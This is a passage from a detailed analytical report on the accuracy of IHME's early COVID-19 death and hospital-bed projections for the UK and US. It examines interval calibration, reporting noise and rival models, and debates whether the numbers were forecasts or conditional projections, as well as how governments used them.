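Some of the errors were pessimistic. On 7 April IHME projected 66,314 deaths in the United Kingdom by 4 August, the most in Europe, with daily deaths peaking at 2,932 on 17 April. According to CNN (2020), the British government was hoping for 20,000 to 30,000 deaths, based on work at Imperial College. Sylvia Richardson, a Cambridge statistician, told reporters that methods like IHME's were extremely sensitive and that the projection would probably change dramatically as data came in.

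The first announcement gave a range of 55,022 to 79,995 deaths, which made the forecast look far more certain than it was. IHME's *Correction in Uncertainty Intervals for Cumulative COVID-19 Death Forecasts in Europe* (2020) attributed the mistake to an upload error and changed the range to 14,573 to 219,211.

Richardson was right about the changes. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that within about a week IHME had cut its central estimate to 23,791. James Naismith, an Oxford structural biologist, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the second update of the IHME models for COVID-19* that this was the second significant update since 8 April. He still supported publishing the projections, because the team had been explicit about the uncertainty in them. On 17 April IHME raised the estimate to 37,521.

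The official British count on 4 August was about 46,000. (A week later the government stopped counting deaths more than 28 days after a positive test, which lowered the total to about 41,000.) Against the count of 46,000, the first projection was 44% too high, the revised one was 48% too low, and the third was 18% too low. The quick revision, which had seemed to bring IHME into line with British expectations, replaced an overestimate with a proportionally larger underestimate.

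The first projection was too high because its peak was too high. It put the peak at 2,932 deaths on 17 April, but on 13 April the health department's count of hospital deaths rose by 778. The projected curve was also narrow. Its total of 66,314 deaths was only about 23 times the peak day's deaths, which left about 11 times that day's deaths for the period after the peak, far fewer than a decline at Italy's pace would have produced. The steep decline had therefore partly offset the excessive peak. When the team lowered the peak and kept a fast decline, the projected total fell much too far. It rose again with the release that first allowed for longer peaks.

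## How accurate were the forecasts and their stated uncertainty?

Every projection of total US deaths that IHME published between 26 March and 12 May 2020 was too low. On 6 August, IHME (2020) put US deaths so far at 158,000. Johns Hopkins had counted 160,000 by the next day, according to People's Daily Online (2020). Both figures are consistent with roughly 155,000 deaths by 4 August, when most of the projections ended.

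| Release | Projected deaths | 95% interval | Error against 155,000 | Did the interval contain 155,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | 48% too low | Yes |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 | 40% too low | Yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | 47% too low | No |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | 61% too low | No |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 | 52% too low | No |
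| 29 April | 72,433 | about 60,000 to 115,000 | 53% too low | No |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | 13% too low | Yes |
| 12 May | 147,040 | 113,182 to 226,971 | 5% too low | Yes |

The first two intervals contained the outcome only because they were wide. The upper limit fell after the team re-estimated the model on 5 April, and none of the four April intervals from then on contained the outcome.

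The eight rows are weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be, because they all concern the same epidemic and the same final count. IHME had also assumed that states would keep their distancing measures. If deaths had kept falling at their late-April pace, with no effect from reopening, the total would have been about 119,000 by the rough calculation given earlier. The intervals of 5, 17 and 27 April would have contained that total, and the interval of 29 April would have just missed it. The central estimates would still have been far too low.

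The reasons for a missed forecast could differ between states. Lohr (2020), in *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April*, re-examined IHME's 13 April projection that Arizona's daily deaths would peak at the beginning of May. They were still rising at the end of July, by which time the cumulative count was outside the 95% interval. Lohr pointed to restaurants and other businesses reopening on 11 May, nearly three weeks earlier than the model assumed, and questioned whether Arizona would ever have followed the path of the European and Asian places used for the estimates. The model's symmetrical curve did not explain this miss, because Arizona had not yet reached the part of the curve where deaths fall.

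### Forecasts for the next day

Judging whether the intervals were generally the right width requires many forecasts and outcomes, not just one total in August. IHME made this possible by publishing a central estimate and a 95% interval for every state and every day. The share of actual counts that falls inside such intervals is called their coverage, and it should be about 95%. Evaluators also group forecasts by how far ahead they look. A forecast made k days in advance is called k-step-ahead, so a forecast for tomorrow is one-step-ahead.

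High coverage alone doesn't show that forecasts are useful, because a forecaster can raise it by widening the intervals. A commenter on the statistics blog post *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* gave the extreme example of a forecaster who says that deaths will lie between zero and infinity in 48 states and makes an absurdly precise wrong guess for the other two. These forecasts would have 96% coverage but be worthless.

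*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) treated IHME's model as a black box and compared its intervals with the daily deaths that Johns Hopkins reported for each state. The results for next-day forecasts are below, with weekdays added here.

| Day forecast | Version | States inside the interval | States below it | States above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 March | March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
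| Tuesday 31 March | March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Wednesday 1 April | March | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Thursday 2 April | March | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Saturday 4 April | April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Wednesday 8 April | April | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Monday 13 April | April | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Friday 17 April | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuesday 28 April | April | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Wednesday 29 April | April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
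| Saturday 2 May | May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the March model, between 51% and 76% of states fell outside an interval that should have excluded only 5%. Marchant and colleagues give the range as 49% to 73% in their discussion section, which contradicts their table. The 49% looks like the share of states inside the interval on 2 April. They also date the April and May versions a day or two before IHME announced them, probably because each release started from slightly older data.

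Coverage in April was far better, at 74% to 100%. To find out why, Marchant and colleagues divided the width of each state's interval on its projected peak day by the central estimate. This ratio rose sharply with the April model and fell again with the May one. The central estimates had not improved. The typical next-day forecast was less accurate on 4 and 13 April than in March, on a scale from 0.5 (perfect) to 1 (worst) that avoids infinite percentage errors when a state has no deaths. For forecasts four days ahead, typical errors did not differ detectably between the dates tested.

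Coverage improved because the intervals became wider. Marchant and colleagues criticize the model for this width and doubt that anyone could plan with such forecasts. The wider intervals were less useful, but they were still a correction. A forecaster who makes large errors should publish wide intervals, and the March intervals had made the next day's deaths look much more predictable to hospitals and governors than they were.

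Even the April intervals may have been slightly too narrow at first. Three of the six April coverage figures are below 88%, which is too low to attribute to chance with about fifty states, according to the test that Marchant and colleagues used. But the test assumes that forecast errors are independent across states, and there is good reason to doubt that.

### How much was the fault of the counts?

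Several commenters on *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* thought the evaluation was unfair because IHME's curves were smooth while reported deaths fluctuated sharply from day to day. One noticed that the forecasts were too low in some states on 31 March and too high in the same states on 1 April.

The weekday pattern in the table points to delays in reporting. On Monday 30 March nearly half the states reported fewer deaths than the forecast's lower limit, and on Tuesday more than half reported more than its upper limit. An epidemic does not change that much in a day, but reported deaths can when health offices fall behind at the weekend and then catch up. In *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US using social-distancing measures*, Woody, Tec and colleagues (2020) also found that deaths were under-reported at weekends, and they corrected for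 this in a rival model.

The May release gives a cleaner view of the weekly cycle, because forecasts from a single release covered four days in a row.

| Day forecast | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Sunday 3 May | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Monday 4 May | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Tuesday 5 May | 55% | 25% | 20% |

Marchant and colleagues concluded that the May model systematically overestimated daily deaths. Most of the imbalance toward overestimates had gone by Tuesday. Late reporting explains that pattern at least as well as a bad forecast does, and four days of data are too few to tell which was responsible.

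Coverage on the Tuesday was still only 55%, so the May intervals were too narrow even on a day when the misses were fairly balanced. A likely cause is that IHME's team smoothed the data before fitting the May model. They applied a three-day average to the cumulative totals ten times, so each figure blended counts from up to ten days on either side. An interval for such a smooth series describes the trend, and single-day counts vary much more widely around it.

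Marchant and colleagues objected that a local official has to cope with what actually happens, and that the risk attached to a twenty-day average is the wrong one to plan for. This objection is only partly right for hospital beds. A patient occupies a bed for a week or more, so the number of occupied beds is a kind of running total, and a late batch of death certificates does not change it. But IHME presented its ranges as 95% intervals for daily deaths, and as such they were badly wrong.

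Some of IHME's intervals were too narrow to be correct as ranges for actual daily death counts. A commenter who downloaded the data found an interval of 129 to 131 deaths for one day and 29 to 29 for another. In a place that averages 29 deaths a day, chance alone would make the daily count vary from about 19 to 40.

Noise in the daily counts can also explain a result that puzzled the evaluators, since forecasts should improve as the day approaches. For 1 April, the count fell inside the forecast interval in 43% of states when the forecast was made three days ahead, 37% when it was made two days ahead and only 24% when it was made the day before. The noise in a single day's count is the same whenever the forecast is made, so if the intervals narrow as the day approaches, more counts will fall outside them.

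Among the 25 states whose deaths exceeded the upper limit on 31 March, the errors of the one-day and two-day forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 96%). Marchant and colleagues inferred that the extra day of data had done little to help. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they compared both forecasts with the same count, so any backlog that a state cleared on 31 March affected both errors.

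None of this makes the longer forecasts reliable. From 17 April, the typical next-day forecast was too low on all three days that Marchant and colleagues could test, and on 29 April deaths in Ohio and Pennsylvania far exceeded the forecasts. Those three days were a Friday, a Tuesday and a Wednesday, so the weekly cycle may have contributed. A curve that fell too steeply would have caused the same error, and the error would have continued week after week.

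### An error in the arithmetic of uncertainty

Woody and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, traced part of the problem to the flaw described earlier: the March program treated the errors in successive cumulative totals as independent. Their appendix shows why they cannot be. Let r be the cumulative death rate on day t, and let y be the deaths per head that day t + 1 adds to it. Then

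$$\operatorname{cov}(r_t,\, r_{t+1}) = \operatorname{var}(r_t) + \operatorname{cov}(r_t,\, y_{t+1})$$

The first term on the right is always positive, so successive totals can be uncorrelated only if the second term is negative and exactly as large. An unusually high total would then have to cause a compensating shortfall in deaths the next day, and nothing in an epidemic has that effect. Taking logarithms, as IHME did, does not solve the problem.

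To illustrate the size of the mistake, suppose a state averages 100 deaths a day and each day's count varies only by chance, independently of the others, with a variance of 100. The ten-day total then has a variance of 1,000, the eleven-day total has a variance of 1,100, and the covariance between them is 1,000. Their correlation is 1,000/√(1,000 × 1,100), or about 0.95, whereas the March program assumed it was zero.

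The remedy is to fit the deaths that each day adds. Woody and colleagues kept IHME's bell curve for expected daily deaths, λ. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so they could write

$$\log \lambda(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2$$

and estimate the three coefficients with a standard type of regression for counts. They assumed that actual deaths follow a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is λ(1 + λ/r). Here r is a number estimated from the data (no relation to the death rate above), and the smaller it is, the more the counts scatter. With 50 expected deaths and r = 10, the standard deviation is about 17, compared with 7 if chance were the only source of variation. That leaves room for clumsy reporting.

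Woody and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 3 April and compared its projections with deaths over the following 13 days. Their average error was 13.2 deaths per state per day, against 22.8 for IHME's model, and 98.4% of the counts fell inside their 95% intervals. They had also replaced government orders with mobile-phone data and dropped every foreign country from the fit, so the test does not show how much any one change contributed. The test covered only one period, which ended a week before the date on their paper, so it was less demanding than a test of forecasts published in advance.

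The UT Austin and IHME models soon disagreed sharply. For 30 April, UT Austin's *New Model Forecasts When States Likely to See Peak in COVID-19* listed 75 deaths in Illinois, compared with IHME's 2, and 134 in Pennsylvania, compared with IHME's 35.

It is less clear how much the correlation error contributed to the failure of IHME's intervals. Woody and colleagues illustrated the error with the 5 April projections for Italy and Spain, where actual deaths soon fell outside the 95% interval, and thought it probably accounted for much of the miss. According to Aravkin, however, the team switched that same day to intervals based on its past forecast errors. If he was right about the date, the correlation error did not affect the Italian and Spanish intervals, and the steep fall of the curve is the more likely cause of the miss.

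The Texas model's later record supports the same conclusion. Chin, Samia and colleagues tested it on New York State in *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020). They found that 14.6% of daily death counts fell outside its prediction intervals one day ahead, rising to 67.5% fourteen days ahead. The model also tended to underestimate deaths. Treating daily errors correctly gives sound intervals if deaths follow a bell curve, but it doesn't account for deaths that stay high after the peak.

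### Four models in New York

Chin and colleagues compared daily death forecasts for New York from four models between 25 March and 5 June. The models were IHME's, the Texas model, one from Los Alamos National Laboratory and one by Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist. All four had published 95% intervals or intervals that could be converted to that level. The paper shares five authors with *Learning as We Go*, so the two are not independent checks on IHME.

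All four did badly. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the death count that the modellers had used to fit their model, and shorter-range predictions were not noticeably more accurate. Coming within 10% is a strict but reasonable standard for a noisy daily figure. If chance were the only source of scatter, a perfect forecast of the trend would meet it on about 97% of days when deaths averaged 500, and on about half of days when they averaged 50.

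IHME's intervals for New York changed in the same way as those for the rest of the country. The figures combine forecasts made one to fourteen days ahead.

| Forecasts made | Daily deaths outside IHME's 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Late March | 45.7% |
| 3 April to 3 May | 26.0% |
| From 4 May | 47.4% |

In the middle period, the intervals were about 300 to 2,000 deaths wide, in a state where daily deaths peaked at around 800. More than a quarter of the counts still fell outside the intervals.

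Other models' intervals also missed many of the actual counts. Over the whole period, 31.1% of counts fell outside Gu's intervals, though the intervals improved from May. The Los Alamos intervals came closest to their stated coverage in fourteen-day forecasts, where 9.1% of counts fell outside them, but 40% did in one-day forecasts. Los Alamos published its first forecast on 16 April, after New York had made its main decisions. In late March, IHME's model was the only one of the four that existed.

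Sources disagreed on how many people had died. Chin and colleagues plotted five sources of daily deaths for New York and found large differences between them. IHME used The New York Times' count, which included only confirmed COVID-19 deaths until probable deaths were added on 7 May, producing a sudden spike. Gu and Los Alamos used Johns Hopkins' daily reports. Johns Hopkins also kept a corrected series, in which the corrections made New York's death count for 19 April negative. The Texas team switched from The New York Times' count to the corrected series in May and had to delete the negative value first.

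Discrepancies between the sources' counts explain some of the apparent difference in accuracy between models. In most pairings of a model with a source, fewer than 30% of forecasts came within 10% of the source's count. The two exceptions were IHME's model measured against the Johns Hopkins daily reports and Los Alamos's measured against The New York Times. In both cases, the modellers had fitted their model to a different source.

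### Intensive-care beds

IHME built the model to plan hospital capacity, so its bed forecasts are a fairer test than its forecasts of daily deaths. They are also much harder to check, because states reported hospital use in different ways or not at all. New York is the best-documented case. IHME's was the only early model with daily forecasts of intensive-care use there, and Chin and colleagues compared them with the number of beds in use.

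Between 25 and 31 March, IHME published several forecasts of hospital bed use on 1 April. Their intervals were roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but none contained the actual number, which was much lower. Hospitals can still move staff and equipment a week ahead, and the forecasts failed at that range while New York was preparing for its peak. IHME's revision soon showed that the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths used in March was too high, which inflated every bed forecast based on it, so noise in the death reports is a poor excuse for the errors.

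From the third week of April until early June, the central estimates of bed use were too low rather than too high. The paper also states that the estimates began to match actual use in early May, which fits only if the remaining gap was small. Projected deaths were falling too steeply, and projected bed use fell with them. In late April, IHME projected that New York would have no COVID-19 patients in intensive care by the middle of May.

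Forecasts that were too high in March led hospitals to prepare for patients who never came, and Chin and colleagues blame them for a harmful decision about nursing homes. A forecast that was too low in late April could have encouraged a hospital to close its extra wards while they were still full.

### How later versions compared with other models

IHME's defenders can point to two large evaluations in which its forecasts did respectably. Both mostly concern later models.

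IHME's own researchers ran one of the evaluations. They screened 386 COVID-19 models and kept the few that covered at least five countries and had an archive of dated forecasts. Unlike most groups, IHME had published its old forecasts in a form that anyone could check, which is a large part of why its errors are so well known.

In the preprint *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested July 2020 forecasts of cumulative deaths. IHME's median error was 10.6% at six weeks, tied with Los Alamos for the lowest, and 23.7% at twelve weeks, the lowest. In the published version, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) used October 2020 forecasts instead. IHME's error was 9.4% at six weeks and 24.6% at twelve, the second-lowest both times, behind a model from the University of Southern California.

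These figures are for a model that did not exist in April. On 29 May, IHME completely replaced the fitted bell curve with a spline, a flexible line made of smoothly joined pieces, which followed the relationship between deaths and cases. It kept the SEIR stage introduced with the May model. The Friedman and colleagues preprint treats IHME's three models separately because they "rely upon fundamentally different assumptions", but the published paper groups them under one name. Someone who read only the published paper could easily think the spring forecasts were as accurate as the autumn ones.

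Measuring error in cumulative deaths also makes every model look more accurate, because the total includes people who died before the forecast. IHME's projection of 4 May was 13% too low on this measure, but the total included about 68,000 deaths that had already happened. The model projected about 66,000 more by 4 August and about 87,000 occurred, so its projection of new deaths was 24% too low. As the total grows, the same error in new deaths becomes a smaller percentage of it.

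In the preprint's test of peak dates, the older curve-fitting model had a median error of 27 days for forecasts made eight weeks before a peak. That equalled the best of the models compared, while Los Alamos's model had a median error of 54 days. A forecast that is wrong by almost four weeks is still of little use to a hospital deciding when to cancel operations. The models generally predicted peaks earlier than they occurred.

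The other evaluation has a stronger design. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where modelling teams submitted forecasts every week in a common format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in the fifty states, one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Members of the IHME, Texas and Los Alamos teams are among the paper's many authors. IHME's entry is labelled IHME-SEIR, so the results are of almost no use for judging the March and April models.

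Their main score deals with the weakness of coverage by charging for width. For a single interval it is

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, and a lower score is better. In the paper's example, a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die. The width is 20, the miss is 10 and 2/α is 4, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. A cautious forecaster who had said 0 to 100 would have covered the outcome and scored 100, which is worse. The full score is a weighted sum over many intervals and the error of the central estimate.

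Cramer and colleagues then compared each model with a baseline that used the latest week's deaths as its central forecast for the weeks ahead.

| Model | Score relative to the baseline | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| University of Massachusetts | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Los Alamos | 0.85 | 83% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

IHME ranked twelfth of 28 models, with 21% less error than the baseline. Nine models did no better than the baseline. Only five models had lower coverage than IHME, whose 50% intervals contained 25% of outcomes. IHME's central forecasts were reasonably accurate, but its stated uncertainty was still far too small more than a year after Marchant and colleagues first criticized it.

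Rankings like these depend on the period and the measure. In Gu's weekly comparison, *Historical Performance*, five models almost always took the top three places for state forecasts. They included Gu's own and one from the University of California, Los Angeles, but not IHME's. In the longer evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, the Los Angeles model did much worse than the baseline, with 31% coverage. Only the combined forecast beat the baseline in every location, although it was rarely the best forecast for any given week.

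The main comparison also extended only four weeks ahead, and errors at four weeks were already about 76% larger than at one week. IHME's projection of 17 April extended almost sixteen weeks ahead. Only two teams regularly sent the Hub twenty-week forecasts for all fifty states, and their average scores at twenty weeks were about three to four times as bad as at one week. The scores worsened mostly because the forecasts were too low, as the modellers had not allowed for deaths to rise again.

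## Was it a forecast, or a statement of what would happen under full distancing?

Far more Americans had died by August 2020 than IHME's April model projected. Whether this proves the model wrong depends partly on whether its numbers were forecasts or conditional projections. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if a named condition held. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) argued that IHME's early numbers were conditional projections that critics had mistaken for forecasts. S. Andrew Schroeder, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, disclosed that he had spent several months at IHME as a visiting fellow in 2010 and had since co-written and co-edited work with Murray. He had not spoken to anyone there since the pandemic began.

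### Schroeder's argument

Schroeder defends the version of 8 April, which projected about 60,000 deaths. He starts from the heading on IHME's website, "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020." The site defined full distancing to mean that every state would adopt all four kinds of government order that the model counted, would do so within seven days, and would keep them until 30 May. The research question in IHME's March paper was also conditional on states maintaining their distancing measures.

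Many places never closed down as completely as the projection assumed, and few that did were willing to stay closed for two months. Schroeder concludes that a death toll above 60,000 cannot by itself refute the projection, because the projection was conditional on full distancing, which the country did not carry out.

He concedes that IHME's staff talked as if they were forecasting, but doesn't think this settles the question. He imagines an economic model titled "Economic Projections, Assuming Trump Wins Re-election." Once the polls showed that Trump was likely to lose, reading its results as a forecast would make little sense, whatever the modellers had intended.

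The analogy works only if readers in early April could see that the condition would fail. They had some warning, since an NPR report carried by KCUR (2020) on 2 April noted that the model assumed distancing until 1 June, while the federal guidelines ran only to 30 April. But according to IHME's later paper *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, all fifty states had adopted some distancing measures by 23 March. Lohr thought the modellers had no reason in mid-April to expect Arizona to reopen as early as it did.

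Schroeder also argues that forecasters would have given reasons to expect every state to comply, and that IHME gave none. But the March paper did give a reason to expect compliance, at least at the start. It justified the seven-day assumption by "the rapid adoption of these measures in nearly all states."

### What IHME's staff thought they were doing

From the first day, IHME presented its projections both as forecasts and as conditional on distancing. The headline of its 26 March press release used the word "forecasts", and the line below it began "Assuming Strong Social Distancing". On 5 April Murray said that the forecasts assumed distancing until the end of May, and repeated his warning against relaxing it. In a July New York Times report quoted on Digby's Blog (2020), IHME's researchers said they had often given Birx's team the same caution.

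On 17 April, however, Murray answered critics by comparing IHME's work to forecasting the economy and the weather. Weather forecasting is Schroeder's example of an unconditional prediction. Later that month Murray defended the model, saying "We were willing to make a forecast," and expressed surprise that most states had not taken the measures the model assumed.

That surprise counts against Schroeder's reading. Someone who projects deaths under full distancing and expects full distancing is forecasting those deaths. The most natural interpretation is that IHME made a forecast, stated the assumption it depended on, and expected that assumption to hold. Readers could still use the number as a conditional projection, as Schroeder recommends, but then they have to ask whether the projection was a good one.

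### Buying ventilators and closing schools

According to Schroeder, a hospital administrator buying ventilators needs a forecast of how many patients will actually need them, and a restaurant owner planning shifts needs one of when it will be safe to open.

Anyone who forecasts deaths in California has to guess what the governor will do, so the governor can't use that forecast to decide whether to close schools. The governor needs one projection for closing them, another for leaving them open, and ideally more for the options in between. IHME's early model supplied only a projection for strict, lasting distancing. It therefore could not show how many more people would die if a state relaxed its measures early, which is why Schroeder calls the White House's use of it to support a short extension a misuse.

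Other modellers were already offering alternative scenarios. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts for the United States*, a web page from April 2020, listed a single entry for IHME but three versions of a Columbia University model, in which people cut their contacts by 20%, 30% or 40%. Columbia's versions were not quite what a governor needed either, since a governor cannot order a 30% cut in contacts, but they showed how much the projections depended on behaviour.

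The distinction is sound, but it creates a difficulty for IHME, which had built its model for hospitals. Schroeder replies that the Seattle area closed down early, so the conditional projection may have amounted to a forecast for hospitals there. That argument doesn't help hospitals elsewhere. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* reports that officials in Hawaii consulted the model when deciding whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into wards. They needed to know how many patients to expect.

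### The 47,000 deaths

Schroeder also uses the projection to estimate how many more people died because distancing was weaker. About 107,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of May. If about 60,000 would have died under full distancing, the failure to adopt it had caused about 47,000 deaths by then. Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths* gave the 60,000 as a total for the beginning of August, not the end of May, but this makes little difference because the model projected very few deaths after May.

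He cautions that the figure of 47,000 is right only if the model was accurate, and that it covers only deaths attributed to COVID-19. A longer lockdown would probably have meant fewer road deaths and more deaths from domestic violence.

Schroeder's argument depends almost entirely on the condition about accuracy. IHME's 17 April release had almost the same central estimate, 60,308, with an interval from 34,063 to 140,381. Subtracting those limits from 107,000 gives a range from 73,000 more deaths under weaker measures to 33,000 fewer. Given the model's own uncertainty, the comparison can't establish that weaker measures caused any additional deaths, though there are much better reasons to think they did. Schroeder deliberately leaves the intervals out of his defence, but they matter for this subtraction.

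The central figure is doubtful too. If deaths had kept falling from 4 May at their late-April pace, about 97,000 people would have died by the end of May. On this rough calculation, any loosening of behaviour that spring accounts for at most about 10,000 of the 47,000. The other 37,000 could reflect American measures that were too weak from the start or a projected curve that fell too steeply, but the subtraction attributes all of them to weak measures.

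Schroeder argues that 60,000 was at least a reasonable figure by pointing to Germany, which has about a quarter of the American population and had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to about 36,000 in the United States. But Italy also had a strict national lockdown, and on 4 May IHME projected 31,458 deaths there by August. At that rate, the United States would have had about 170,000. Strict measures can lead to either result, depending largely on how far the virus has spread before they begin.

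### Which condition?

Schroeder's defence works only if the projections depended on a definite condition, and in April IHME's staff did not agree on one. When CNN (2020) asked them why the model projected no deaths after 21 June, they gave several answers within three days. Later that month, IHME and the CDC described the assumption differently again.

| Source of the description | What the projection assumed |
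|---|---|
| Earlier website text, since deleted | Distancing until 4 August |
| Website heading, 8 April | Full distancing through May |
| Ali Mokdad to CNN, 8 April | Measures in place until August |
| Murray to CNN, 9 April | Distancing until the end of May, then other measures that prevent any resurgence |
| Statement to CNN, 9 April | Distancing until deaths fall below 0.3 per million |
| IHME press release, 17 April | No future changes in government orders |
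| CDC forecast page, 19 April | Existing measures continue |

Murray admitted to CNN that the team needed to communicate this more clearly, and said it should probably stop showing July and August. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, called the assumption that countries would prevent the virus from returning "huge and probably unrealistic".

The differences affect what counts as a test of the model. If the condition was full distancing in every state, the country did not meet it. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) described IHME's model as conditional on existing measures continuing, a condition most states met for the rest of April. IHME's technical appendix still allowed states 21 days to adopt missing measures, so even the 17 April version had no single agreed condition.

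### Errors that came too early, or in the wrong direction

The dates are stronger evidence than the wording. The 8 April version assumed that the remaining states would act by 15 April. Deaths typically come about three weeks after infection, so most people who died in April had caught the virus before that deadline. Yet the death count passed 60,000 before the end of the month, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. By 4 May it had reached 68,762, according to a Reuters report carried by the World Economic Forum (2020). That total included several thousand presumed deaths added by New York City, but it would have exceeded 60,000 without them. Even if every state had complied from 15 April, the projection would almost certainly have been too low.

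The same reasoning applies with more force to the March model's next-day forecasts, because a governor who lifts an order in May can't affect the number of deaths on 1 April. Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals for these forecasts missed the actual count in most states.

The assumption of full distancing also can't explain some of the errors. If people distanced less than the model assumed, there would be more patients, which might explain why projections of deaths or beds were too low. But IHME's late-March projections of the hospital beds needed in New York were far too high.

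New York is also the best American test of the long-range projection, because it closed down early and was not among the states easing their stay-at-home orders at the start of May. On 27 March, IHME projected 10,243 deaths for the state, with an upper limit of 26,444. Findl and Suárez compare this with the 31,125 deaths recorded by 22 June. The comparison is slightly unfair because the recorded total includes presumed deaths. If these made up 5,000 of the total, the remaining 26,125 would fall just inside the interval, but would still be about two and a half times the central estimate.

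In Italy and Spain, where governments had imposed national lockdowns, deaths also fell much more slowly than projected. On 4 May IHME raised its projections by 10% for Spain, 13% for Italy, 15% for France and 50% for the United Kingdom. These increases did not come from its new transmission model, which it had not yet applied to Europe, or from American reopening. A week later Murray said IHME now expected slower declines after the peak in American states as well.

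Arizona fits Schroeder's defence better. Restaurants reopened there on 11 May, and Lohr adds that in May and June tests were hard to get and results could take ten days or more, so the state lacked the testing programme that was supposed to replace distancing. IHME's projection therefore didn't cover much of the summer's death toll. Even so, the model projected that daily deaths would fall from early May, and reopening doesn't explain why they didn't fall before June, because the deaths it caused would mostly have come in June or later.

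### What could have refuted it?

Robert Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, objects to this style of defence in general. He was writing about Imperial's model, whose defenders made the opposite excuse, that its projections were too high because people had not carried on as normal. He argues that it is a defect if nobody can test a projection, because the modellers never find out what to fix. He suggests looking for places where actual policy came close to the assumed scenario. Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of science, also thinks such tests are difficult but possible, and calls it "extremely convenient" when no real place could ever satisfy a model's proviso.

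For IHME, this test depends on how many measures count as full distancing. The website listed four, but the program treated any three as enough. New York met the condition under the program's rule, and the projection failed badly there. If a state needed all four, almost none qualified, because in early April only Alaska had a travel restriction that IHME counted. Anyone who defends the projection using the stricter rule has to explain why the program gave New York full credit for three measures.

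Researchers can sometimes test a conditional projection afterwards by rerunning the model with what governments actually did. That would not have worked well with the early IHME model, because it counted the days until a state imposed its measures but had no input for the day the state lifted them.

Reading the numbers as conditional projections also makes them harder to justify. A forecast can be accurate because a pattern happens to continue, even if the forecaster doesn't know its cause. But anyone who tells a governor that 60,000 people will die if every state closes down is making a claim about what closing down causes. Lohr warns that the places that ordered distancing may have differed in other ways, such as mask-wearing, so the orders alone might not produce the same curves elsewhere. And if Findl and Suárez are right that the early model described the epidemic without explaining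 it, it was poorly suited to the purpose Schroeder assigns to it.

Schroeder answers the crudest criticism, which attributed the whole difference between the projected 60,000 deaths and the August death toll to modelling error. States reopened, and the model had not projected what would happen if they did. He is also right that readers should have treated 60,000 as close to a best case and expected more deaths. But he allows that there may be other grounds for criticism, and several remain: the steep projected decline in deaths, the narrow uncertainty intervals in March, the overestimate of hospital beds needed, and the 60,000 deaths that had already occurred by the end of April.

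He blames both IHME and its readers for the confusion. Kaplan, the Yale modeller, had predicted this on 31 March, when he told Nautilus that people would see the falling curve and decide they could open restaurants and summer schools by June. Nguyen (2024) argues that scientific advisers should use their own judgement to translate a model's results into a statement of what they think will happen, and why. For IHME, that would have meant publishing, alongside its projection of 60,000 deaths, how likely the team thought fifty governors were to keep their states closed until 30 May.

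## How did governments use the projections?

UW Medicine, the Seattle hospital system that had asked for the model, is the clearest case of an organisation acting on IHME's projections. The White House cited them to support a longer period of distancing, but its coronavirus coordinator had wanted a longer period before the model came out. Chin and colleagues linked New York State's much-criticised order on nursing homes to overestimates of bed need. However, the state issued the order a day before IHME released the model, and they offer no document that connects the two.

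UW Medicine used the projections to postpone non-urgent surgery and plan extra beds. Imperial's national scenarios could not have guided it in the same way. Postponing surgery meant less care for patients without COVID-19, and Washington State turned out to have more hospital capacity than it needed. On 10 April President Trump announced that the governor was returning an Army field hospital, according to the White House transcript. But the planners had to decide in March, when they could not know whether Seattle's outbreak would grow as New York's did.

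### From fifteen days to thirty

On 16 March the federal government issued guidelines called "15 Days to Slow the Spread". Trump then pushed to reopen parts of the country by Easter, 12 April. At a briefing on 29 March, he instead extended the guidelines to 30 April, and Deborah Birx cited IHME's work.

By her account in the White House (2020) transcript, the model supported an estimate that her team had made separately. The team had reviewed 12 models, including Imperial's and Columbia's, and then spent a week or two making its own estimate from reported cases. She said that the team had not known about Murray's group, which "ended up at the same numbers." But the range Trump gave that evening, 100,000 to 200,000 deaths with distancing, was higher than IHME's central estimate of 81,114, whose interval ended at 162,106.

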